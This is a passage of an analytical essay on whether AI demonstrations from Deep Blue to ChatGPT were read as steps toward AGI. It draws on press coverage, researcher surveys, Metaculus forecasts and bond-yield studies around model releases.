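IBM tried to stop people from seeing Deep Blue as a thinking machine. The FAQ on its match website said the computer did not use artificial intelligence. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, agreed, saying the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation". The company preferred to talk about other uses for the technology, such as developing drugs and managing nuclear arsenals, as Minocher (2024) recounts in *The technological drama of AI*. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on the match, calls IBM's downplaying of the machine "counter-hype", because the company was presenting its own champion as a harmless idiot savant.

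In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), the computer scientist Richard Korf argued that IBM was wrong to say that Deep Blue did not use AI. He pointed out that it looked ahead through possible moves and scored the positions it reached, a method that AI researchers had developed in the 1950s to play chess. He suspected that IBM avoided the label because AI had a bad name. Since about 1960, researchers had promised almost continuously that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and a company that wanted good publicity would avoid a field with that record. If he was right, IBM's narrow reading of Deep Blue in 1997 owed a lot to marketing. By 2016 AI was fashionable, and DeepMind had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

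Many academics also played down the win. Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, wrote in the New York Times three days after the match that people were rushing to assure the public it had no bearing on AI's future. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the longer version of the article, McDermott (1997) agreed that the machine was too narrow to be intelligent. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue couldn't be intelligent because it searched blindly. He argued that each step of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind, as each neuron's activity does in a brain. In the end he called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, and he saw no big breakthroughs coming.

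The columnist Charles Krauthammer was much more frightened. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), written two weeks after the match, he accepted that Deep Blue was a calculator and quoted Hoane to prove it. But the second game alarmed him. Kasparov had deliberately locked up the position to leave little to calculate. Computers usually drifted in such positions, yet Deep Blue slowly squeezed Kasparov, and grandmasters said they would have taken it for a great human player.

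Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test for chess. In Alan Turing's test, a machine counts as intelligent if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's. Krauthammer admitted that chess was "a very big caveat". But nobody had tried to make Deep Blue play like a human, so he reasoned that enough calculation could turn into intuition by itself, just as enough neurons had turned into minds during evolution. He thought a more general intelligence might take decades and a self-aware one perhaps a few centuries more. He predicted that the technology would "grow ever beyond our control, even our understanding". He was most scared when Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, said nobody could ever know for sure why it had chosen a particular move.

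Krauthammer's column already contains most of the later arguments for worrying about AI. He expected general machine intelligence, thought its makers wouldn't understand it, and feared that it would lack human feelings such as guilt. He drew on Turing, evolution and chaos theory, and cited no one who had warned about superintelligence. Bostrom's book came out seventeen years later. The machine's generality can't explain his reaction, because the computer he was writing about only played chess. His timetable wasn't unusually slow, since Altman, who had read Bostrom, still thought in 2015 that superintelligence was probably decades away.

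Krauthammer had been alarmed for more than a year. In Time magazine he had called Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov, a single game in February 1996, "species-defining", and complained that the New York Times had put the news on page A32. During the 1997 rematch, the Times reported that pundits had already been calling it another milestone in the "inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". The day after it ended, The Harvard Crimson's *Computer chess is just not real* predicted a week of editorials about "the sorry fate of modern man". A writer in Prospect's *The next move* recalled people telling each other that the machines had won, but argued that the dread was misplaced because people would make the next move and the computer would not.

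Some interpretations were hopeful. John Arquilla, a professor at a US Navy graduate school, expected people and intelligent machines to get along. In *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* (1997), he imagined humans helping their thinking machines to "begin to contemplate the sublime". Ten years later, *The Human Checkmate* in The New Atlantis looked back on a match that many people had taken as a sign that machines might one day replace humans as the dominant intelligence on earth.

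These quotations can't show how common such views were. The Crimson and Prospect writers described the alarm to mock or calm it, and may have exaggerated it. But if the hypothesis is right, few people should have seen AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI before the arguments about AI risk spread, and in 1997 that view was already familiar enough for writers to make fun of it.

### Watson in 2011

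In February 2011 Watson, an IBM computer that answered questions posed in ordinary English, beat the two best-known champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence for a decade, but few people outside his circle had read him.

IBM no longer avoided the term artificial intelligence. Markoff (2011) wrote in the New York Times article *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that the contest had vindicated a field that was the laughingstock of Silicon Valley in the 1980s. He described the win as a big step toward machines that understand people and "perhaps inevitably, replace some of them". IBM's executives were already planning an assistant for doctors, possibly within eighteen months, and discussing a shopping adviser with an electronics retailer.

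The fears Watson raised came from films and television. When Jennings realised he had lost, he wrote on his screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", adapting a joke from *The Simpsons*. Salon's *“Jeopardy” confirms our darkest technology fears* (2011) opened with a joke about robots enslaving humanity, then said that a real fear lay underneath. People asked David Ferrucci, who led the project, whether Watson was HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told them to think of the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers questions and follow-ups. Neither he nor the people asking seem to have relied on a theory of superintelligence.

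Ben Goertzel knew the arguments about AI risk, hoped to build AGI and had known Yudkowsky since the 1990s. His reaction to Watson is therefore a test of whether knowing the arguments was enough to make someone see a demonstration as a step toward AGI. In *Watson*, Goertzel (2011) admitted to being thrilled by the broadcast, but judged the machine much closer to a "supercharged search engine" than to a "prototype robot overlord". It matched the text of a question against huge quantities of possible answer text, and he thought human intelligence also needed imagination, abstraction and the learning of habits. He still expected Watson's technology to play some part in AGI.

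Ray Kurzweil, who had been expecting superhuman AI for even longer, was more impressed. He called Watson "a stunning example" of computers taking over an ability that had seemed unique to humans, handling complex, nested language. Goertzel, who quoted him, thought Kurzweil fully understood the machine's limits and wondered why it excited him so much. Both men took AGI seriously, so that can't explain their disagreement. Marvin Minsky told National Geographic, for *Watson Wins Jeopardy!* (2011), that Watson might prove to be a major advance because it combined several methods, but that nobody could judge until IBM published a technical report.

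### Counting fears in the newspapers

Quotations can show that someone held a view but not how many people did, and three groups of researchers have tried to count. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers thirty years of the New York Times. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) compares five newspapers. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, draws on a much larger set of American news sources.

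| Study | Sources and years | Material examined | What it found about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986 to mid-2016 | more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots | fear of losing control more than tripled as a share of AI articles since the 1980s |
| Chuan and colleagues | five American papers, 2009 to September 2018 | 399 sampled articles | threat was the main topic of 34 articles |
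| Imbrie and colleagues | 325 American news sources, 2012 to 2020 | 125,567 articles mentioning AI | 480 uses of a "Killer Robots" frame, with the largest share in 2015 |

Fast and Horvitz paid three people to read each newspaper paragraph, rate how hopeful it was about AI, and tick the hopes and fears it expressed from a list. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The fear of losing control rose most clearly in the most recent years they studied, and "doomsday" was among the topics most closely linked with AI between 2010 and 2015. A classifier trained on the newspaper data found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

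So newspaper readers were encountering the idea of uncontrollable AI more often by the time AlphaGo played. The complementary account depends on this, because arguments can't affect how people see a match unless people have heard them. But the data end about three months after the match in Seoul, so they provide little evidence of how people interpreted it.

The evidence also has weaknesses. The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, so most years have a handful. A paragraph counted if even one reader marked it, and when the researchers checked that rule on another fear, military use, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were mistakes. The readers' instructions gave the films *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as examples, so the category can't separate people influenced by Bostrom from people influenced by films.

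Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz weren't sure why, but noted that by then neural networks were working well again and a front-page article had described a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who was later sceptical of OpenAI's Dota project, had co-chaired the panel that met there. So one of the people measuring public worry about AI had helped put that worry on the front page through a mainstream scientific panel, years before Bostrom's book.

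Chuan and colleagues trained students to code 399 whole newspaper articles. Business was the main topic of 143, and articles mentioned benefits slightly more often than risks. Newspapers were vaguer about risks to human existence than about lost jobs or invasions of privacy. About 65% of the articles quoted someone from a company and only 29% quoted a scientist, so AI companies had many more chances than their academic critics to explain AI systems to readers.

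Two-thirds of the articles that Chuan and colleagues drew their sample from were in the New York Times, so their results partly repeat those of Fast and Horvitz. (Their total of 2,485 articles exceeds the sum of the five papers' counts by 274, exactly the Los Angeles Times's count, so they probably counted that paper twice.) The sample includes only about six articles from 2011, too few to draw conclusions about Watson. Threat became a more common topic up to 2018, which could reflect the warnings, better AI, or the wave of new articles that followed AlphaGo.

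Imbrie and colleagues counted articles that used particular words near a mention of AI. The terms for their Killer Robots frame included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but most were about autonomous weapons. The share of AI articles using these terms peaked in 2015, when a campaign against autonomous weapons was active in the press. One might expect a jump in 2016 if Bostrom had prepared journalists to see AlphaGo as a threat. By 2020 the share had fallen to 0.2%, partly because routine business news about AI increased the total number of articles. Musk was the person the Killer Robots articles mentioned most often. More than 95% of all the AI articles used none of the four frames the team looked for.

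All three studies measured fear, hope or subject matter, but none measured whether reporters treated a demonstration as progress toward general intelligence. A hopeful article can present a demonstration that way as easily as an alarming one can.

### AlphaGo in 2016

Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, used newspapers, books, broadcasts and documentaries to compare the stories that companies and the media told about Deep Blue and AlphaGo. IBM and the broadcasters presented the 1997 match as a fight between humankind and an obscure, humanlike hardware machine. In 2016, DeepMind and the media told a friendlier story, in which people cooperated with transparent software that did not play like a human.

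Fear of AI was less prominent in companies' official accounts of these matches after Bostrom's book than before it. We would expect the opposite if the warnings had made people more fearful of such matches. But DeepMind may have chosen a reassuring message because people had heard the warnings. Official accounts also describe what a company wanted its audience to think, which may not be what the audience thought.

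Minocher doubts that the contrast was so clear. Much of the coverage still pitted man against machine, AlphaGo also depended on powerful hardware, and DeepMind limited its transparency by not giving Go players access to the system. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) made a similar point by comparing Krauthammer's column with a Wired article about AlphaGo and treating both as the same story of a computer becoming human.

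IBM and DeepMind differed in what they said would come next. IBM promised other uses for a fast computer. In a statement quoted by Prisco, Hassabis called AlphaGo's methods "general-purpose" and said he hoped to extend them to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. His description was accurate, and a learning method that works on many problems is much closer to AGI than a fast chess computer. According to Minocher, the news media relied on DeepMind's publications to make sense of the win and told a story of superhuman capacity. Those reporters could have come to see AlphaGo as a step toward AGI because of DeepMind's publicity, without reading Bostrom.

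The Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. Cultural differences, including what Go means in each country, may explain this. According to the Computer History Museum, the investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee called the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and argued that it led the country to invest billions of dollars in AI. If he is right, the match prompted that spending even though Chinese newspapers weren't especially worried about it, and the existing idea that shaped the response was rivalry with the United States.

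Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who interpreted AlphaGo through the risk arguments. He used the match to illustrate a list of concepts about superintelligence. One was that people may fail to recognise a superior plan even after seeing it. He suggested that someone in the eleventh century would dismiss the design of an air conditioner as nonsense, and professionals had similarly taken some of AlphaGo's best moves for mistakes. He also thought the match supported his side of an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a single team with one big insight could leap ahead of everyone else, because DeepMind had overtaken the companies selling Go programs without buying anything from them.

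Yudkowsky added that much of this applied equally to chess programs, which had been far beyond human players for years. He did not need AlphaGo's generality to make those points, so they came more from the idea he brought to the match than from the system itself. Yet Krauthammer, who unlike Yudkowsky was apparently not steeped in arguments about AI risk, had raised nearly the same concern about a very different program in 1997. He worried that Deep Blue's own makers couldn't explain its moves.

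Wired's report from Seoul shows how a journalist could connect AlphaGo's win to warnings about AI risk. Oh-hyoung Kwon, who helped run a startup incubator there, felt sad about Lee's defeat as a fellow human and had become more aware that machines might escape human control. The reporter, not Kwon, likened this to what Musk and Altman had long been warning about. Kwon told the reporter that AlphaGo's win had "made us realize that AI is really near us" and that it was dangerous.

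The blogger who quoted that passage, in *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future*, knew the argument for an intelligence explosion and rejected it. The blogger called it "nonsense" that a machine with an IQ of 150 would sit and think until it had designed one with an IQ of 160, arguing that better AI depends more on experiment and experience than on raw intelligence. AlphaGo nevertheless made the blogger, a former AI sceptic, worry that AI "might be for real", because the program had learned to judge positions by looking at huge numbers of human games, much as brains learn to recognise things. The blogger feared mass unemployment followed by stagnation, but creative intelligence still seemed a long way off.

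People who worked on the dangers of AI did not all agree about AlphaGo either. For *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, Conn (2016) interviewed several experts on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which exists partly to warn about advanced AI. Stuart Russell saw nothing "radically new" in the design. Game programs had searched through moves for decades, neural networks dated from the 1940s, and even the newest ingredient, playing out many quick simulated games, was at least ten years old. Researchers had expected a Go program to need the human skill of dividing the board into separate battles and combining the results. Russell had hoped to see it developed, because an AI acting in the real world would probably need something similar. AlphaGo won without it, so he concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought".

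Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the institute, went further. She noted that DeepMind had combined known components, and suggested that general AI might require fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. Both of them knew the case for AI risk well, but they argued from how the program worked, so their conclusions would make sense to someone unfamiliar with that case.

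In the week of the match, the British Science Association published a survey in which 36% of the public feared that AI would destroy humanity. Respondents had probably answered before they knew who had won, so the figure is better evidence of what people already believed than of how AlphaGo affected them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at Columbia University whom Conn also interviewed, criticized coverage that stirs up fear of future AI, arguing that it makes the technology seem to develop by itself and hides present problems such as bias and privacy.

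Go players had more practical concerns. Minocher read over 800 posts that members of an online Go forum wrote between 2016 and 2020, along with newsletters from the American Go Association. Players couldn't use AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the game, and some responded by supporting an open alternative called Leela Zero. Scholars who write critically about AI have mostly continued to deny that such programs are intelligent at all. Krašovec's *The AI effect today* (2025) describes this denial as the consensus among them and uses AlphaGo as an example, so the narrow reading persisted nine years after the match despite continued warnings.

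### GPT-2, ChatGPT and "Sparks"

OpenAI used the risk arguments more directly when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given, in February 2019. The company said it would not publish the full model because it was worried about malicious uses, such as fake news articles and automated spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted its charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Sutskever had accepted the same reasoning privately in 2016, after Hassabis sent Musk the essay about openness.

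OpenAI's stated fears were about people misusing a text generator, and none depended on AGI. But by withholding the model, OpenAI also signaled to the public that it was powerful, and newspapers reported that its creators thought it might be too dangerous to release. The episode is a strong example for people who believe that warnings act as advertisements. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026, when it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model and issued warnings along with it.

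OpenAI released ChatGPT with much less drama on 30 November 2022, describing it as a free research preview meant to gather feedback from users. In the announcement, the company explained how it had trained the model and admitted that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, but did not claim that AGI was near. ChatGPT nevertheless set off the biggest wave of excitement about AGI. Users may have made the connection themselves because OpenAI's aim of building AGI was publicly known, but they could also ask ChatGPT for a poem and a computer program within the same minute, which nobody could do with AlphaGo.

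In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that people could reasonably view the model as an early but incomplete version of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. They tested GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and found its performance often close to that of humans. They also reported that it planned poorly and could not learn from experience after training, so it fell short of parts of their definition.

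They based their case on those tests, and it didn't depend on Good's argument or Bostrom's. Their discussion of harm was mostly about misinformation, bias and jobs, though they thought that giving such a system its own goals would require great care. They probably got the term in their title from the AGI community. Their employer had just agreed to invest billions in OpenAI, which is a reason to check their judgment but doesn't explain their test results.

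Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", already knew the warnings about AI risk well in 2017, when he looked at OpenAI's Dota project without taking it as a sign of AGI. He saw GPT-4 differently because it could do much more than play a video game.

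## Expert forecasts and market prices around AI releases

Nobody asked Horvitz both before and after he tried GPT-4 how soon he expected AGI. But researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists similar questions since 2012, users of forecasting websites often revise their predicted dates, and investors' trades reveal something about their expectations. Hindsight can't alter these records, and they include people who never wrote an essay about changing their minds.

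### Surveys of AI researchers

Bostrom helped to run an early survey in 2012 and 2013, before his book came out and about three years before AlphaGo played Lee. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Many of the forecasts therefore came from people who had already chosen to think about AGI.

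*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes much broader surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the organisers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The organisers defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. For the 2023 survey, the organisers added four more publication venues. They compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar, according to the journal version by Korzekwa, one of the organisers, and his co-authors.

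A separate team ran a similar survey in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Among the small group who had also answered in 2016, the date for even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, that change could easily be due to chance.

| Survey | Who answered | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, 72 of them from an AGI conference | 2040–2050 |
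| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers, including some from 2016 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, 1,714 of them on this question | 2047 |

AI researchers' average forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, even though they had both demonstrations and warnings to learn from. In those years OpenAI's bots beat the Dota champions, GPT-2 came out and Russell published *Human Compatible*. The complementary account could still be right if few researchers had paid attention to the warnings, as Bengio guessed.

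ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Researchers therefore mostly changed their forecasts for the middle of the century, and had already considered a very early arrival about as likely in 2022.

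Changes in wording could shift the answers even more than the year in which ChatGPT was released did. The organisers asked half the respondents how likely machines were to reach the milestone by a given year, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability. In 2023 the first question produced even odds in 34 years and the second in 17. When the organisers asked other respondents about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds was 2116, about 70 years later than for tasks, and the organisers could not explain the gap. Still, the combined answer to the same two wordings in 2022 was 37 years, longer than either answer in 2023, so researchers do seem to have brought their forecasts forward.

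The survey can't show whether ChatGPT or the warnings caused the change, because they arrived together. Grace and colleagues describe the year before the survey as one that brought ChatGPT, GPT-4 and new chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, along with two widely signed letters about AI safety and the beginnings of regulation in the US, the UK and the EU. One was the letter calling for a pause, and in the other, from May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in calling extinction from AI a risk that deserved global priority. A researcher who answered the survey that October had probably used a chatbot and heard of at least one of the letters. The warnings were also partly a response to the chatbots. Bengio, for example, signed the pause letter after the systems had started to impress him.

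The dates for narrower abilities moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys covered the same 32 tasks, such as writing a hit song, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. These dates had less room to move, since researchers expected most of the tasks within about ten years, but the contrast is still large. The year's events seem to have changed researchers' views of general ability more than their views of particular skills, as we would expect if they read AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI. Either ChatGPT or the letters could have caused this, since ChatGPT was unusually general and the letters were about general AI.

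*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports later forecasts from a different panel, collected in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong forecasting record, by 2047. The institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, which should make it easier to reach than the machines in the earlier surveys. The later date therefore probably reflects a different question and different people rather than growing doubt among experts since 2023.

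The institute's panel has the advantage of following the same people over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed. These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

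### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which it combines into a single distribution. One question, with over 1,900 participants, asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares the median forecast date before and after 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version, revised in July 2026, covers releases from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

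The median moved earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13. That is close to an even split, since a fair coin tossed 30 times would give at least 17 heads about 29% of the time. Forecasters did not treat every new model as bringing AGI closer than they had thought, and a release could disappoint them. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a very early arrival as less likely than it had seemed before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Moving the date later is still a judgment about AGI, because a person with a narrow reading would have no reason to change it in either direction.

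It is hard to be sure that the releases caused these movements. Andrews and Farboodi measured the change from three weeks before each release to three weeks after it. Because 16 of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, almost any change that year happened near some release. The median for this question also depends on robotics, and people can learn little about robotics from a chatbot.

Another Metaculus question asks whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose steeply from January to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and rose again after the release. By the autumn of 2023 it was consistently above 95%. Even around the 13 releases that pushed the other question's forecast to a later date, this probability rose by half a percentage point on average, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17 releases. So forecasters could become slightly more doubtful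 about a particular date while growing more confident that human-level AI was coming.

### A forecast that changed without a demonstration

Members of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI, already knew the risk arguments. They date their forecasts and explain each revision. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reported that member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

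Forecasts moved a great deal in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than any of his colleagues, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group now also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

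The most important reason was a report by METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

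These forecasters knew the risk arguments as well in August as they did in November, so the arguments can't explain why their dates changed. Hearing the case for AI risk again probably wouldn't have moved them either. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found that hearing it at a Harvard talk in March 2026 raised estimates of the danger among newcomers but not among self-described experts.

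But the arguments may have affected how much the forecasters made of METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues saw the start of Good's "intelligence explosion" where someone else might see a software company whose engineers had become more productive. Three of their simpler calculations leave out any further acceleration from automation and still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's fuller model, which includes that acceleration, gives February 2027 under one set of assumptions. So Good's idea may have brought the forecast forward by anything from several months to over a year, but the forecast depended mostly on the rate METR reported. The risk arguments are much more prominent in the group's recommendation of an urgent pause, which it makes because it thinks companies aren't on track to make such a system safe.

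The report also differed from a usual demonstration because readers could not watch a match or try a product. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the evaluators were uncertain how to combine it. Readers had to decide how far to trust METR, and people who had followed its work for years were probably more willing to trust it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes others who shortened their forecasts after the report, but also many sceptics.

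### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Investors risk more money by trading on a belief in AGI than by stating it, so several economists have looked for signs of that belief in the market for US government bonds, where even people with no interest in AI must take a view about the distant future.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of AGI should affect the long-term real interest rate, the yearly return on a long loan after inflation. If investors expect AGI to cause an economic boom, they expect to be much richer in twenty years, so an extra dollar then will be worth less to them than an extra dollar now. They would rather spend today than save, and many would like to borrow against their future wealth. With fewer people lending and more borrowing, the interest rate rises until enough people are willing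 to lend.

Now suppose that investors expect AGI to kill everyone. Savings are useless to people who won't be alive to spend them, so investors save less, and again the interest rate has to rise. The same reasoning applies if AI makes goods so abundant that money no longer matters. A simple version of the standard formula combines these cases:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance that money stops mattering + (γ × expected growth in consumption)

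Impatience is how strongly people prefer to consume now, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which lowers rates because people save more when they are uncertain. In an invented example, if impatience is 1%, γ is 2 and people expect growth of 1% a year, the real rate is 3%. If they come to expect growth of 5%, the rate rises to 11%. If they still expect 1% growth but also a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, it rises to 5%.

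Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Because real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either investors had good reason to think transformative AI unlikely within that period, or the market was badly underestimating its likelihood. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects.

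Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to this argument because economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new kinds of goods, for instance, rich people may still have plenty of uses for an extra dollar, and they would have less reason to stop saving. Caleb Maresca of New York University argues that AI could enrich shareholders while making other people's work less valuable, so the people who set the price of safe bonds may not benefit from the boom. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca reports a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero.

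### What bond prices did

Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea using government bond yields around the same 30 release dates. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up. The researchers chose government bonds because share prices are harder to interpret, since they also depend on companies' future profits.

Long-term yields fell around the releases. The average drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It began before the release dates, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi had found a similar fall in the first version of their paper, which covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan.

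To see whether chance could explain the result, they measured changes in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, changes as extreme as the real ones turned up about 4% of the time using three weeks on either side of each date, but about 13% of the time using six, so the shorter window gives stronger evidence. One release date, the shared launch day of GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, so they also repeated the analysis leaving out each date in turn and got similar results.

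The revised study also compares bond yields with Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the forecast date moved earlier, but showed no clear fall around the other 13. That doesn't prove that the two groups differ, but the ranking of the releases supports a link. Releases that moved the forecast earlier tended to come with larger falls in the ten-year bond yield, with a correlation of about 0.5 over the shorter window and about 0.15 over the longer one.

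So bond investors may well have responded to the same news as the forecasters, but yields moved in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Taken literally with γ at 2, the formula implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance that money stops mattering by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points of growth or almost 3 points of yearly risk. Investors would have become more pessimistic about the economy, or less worried about extinction, while forecasters were predicting that AGI would arrive sooner.

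Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation. Changing fears of extinction can't fully explain these price changes. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after an extinction, so a change in its probability should affect their prices in the same proportion.

Andrews and Farboodi also find the literal reading surprising and consider several others, including Maresca's. Another is that AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. AI could also make US government debt safer by improving the government's finances, but then the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, and it showed no strong pattern. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They conclude that investors take seriously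 the possibility of very large effects from AI, which is a weaker claim than that investors expect AGI.

Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains only closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), the Columbia University economist Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify, such as those from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. His sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones. In the three weeks before and after a release, long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points for the median closed model and rose by roughly 10 for the median open one. When he pooled all 47 models, the change was roughly zero.

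The Metaculus date moved similarly around both kinds of release, so if investors cared only about how close AGI was, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Björkegren suggests that investors may care more about who gains from AI, or that open models lead more firms to borrow to build their own systems. The rise around open models is the less certain part of his result, because in some tests he couldn't distinguish it from the general trend.

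Björkegren did not find that yields moved differently depending on whether the AGI date moved earlier or later, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement, since his ends in August 2025 and includes open models. Among closed models alone, releases that brought the AGI date forward came with a somewhat larger fall in yields, but he calls that estimate extremely imprecise. Neither study can settle the question with a few dozen releases, many of them only days apart.

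### What the figures leave out about risk arguments

Forecasters on Metaculus treated new models as evidence about AGI because they were answering a question about AGI. Bond investors were not, and their trades show no clear sign that they saw the releases as steps toward AGI. They may have seen useful products that would change who earns what, much as Microsoft's executives could see a reason to invest in OpenAI without sharing its hopes for AGI.

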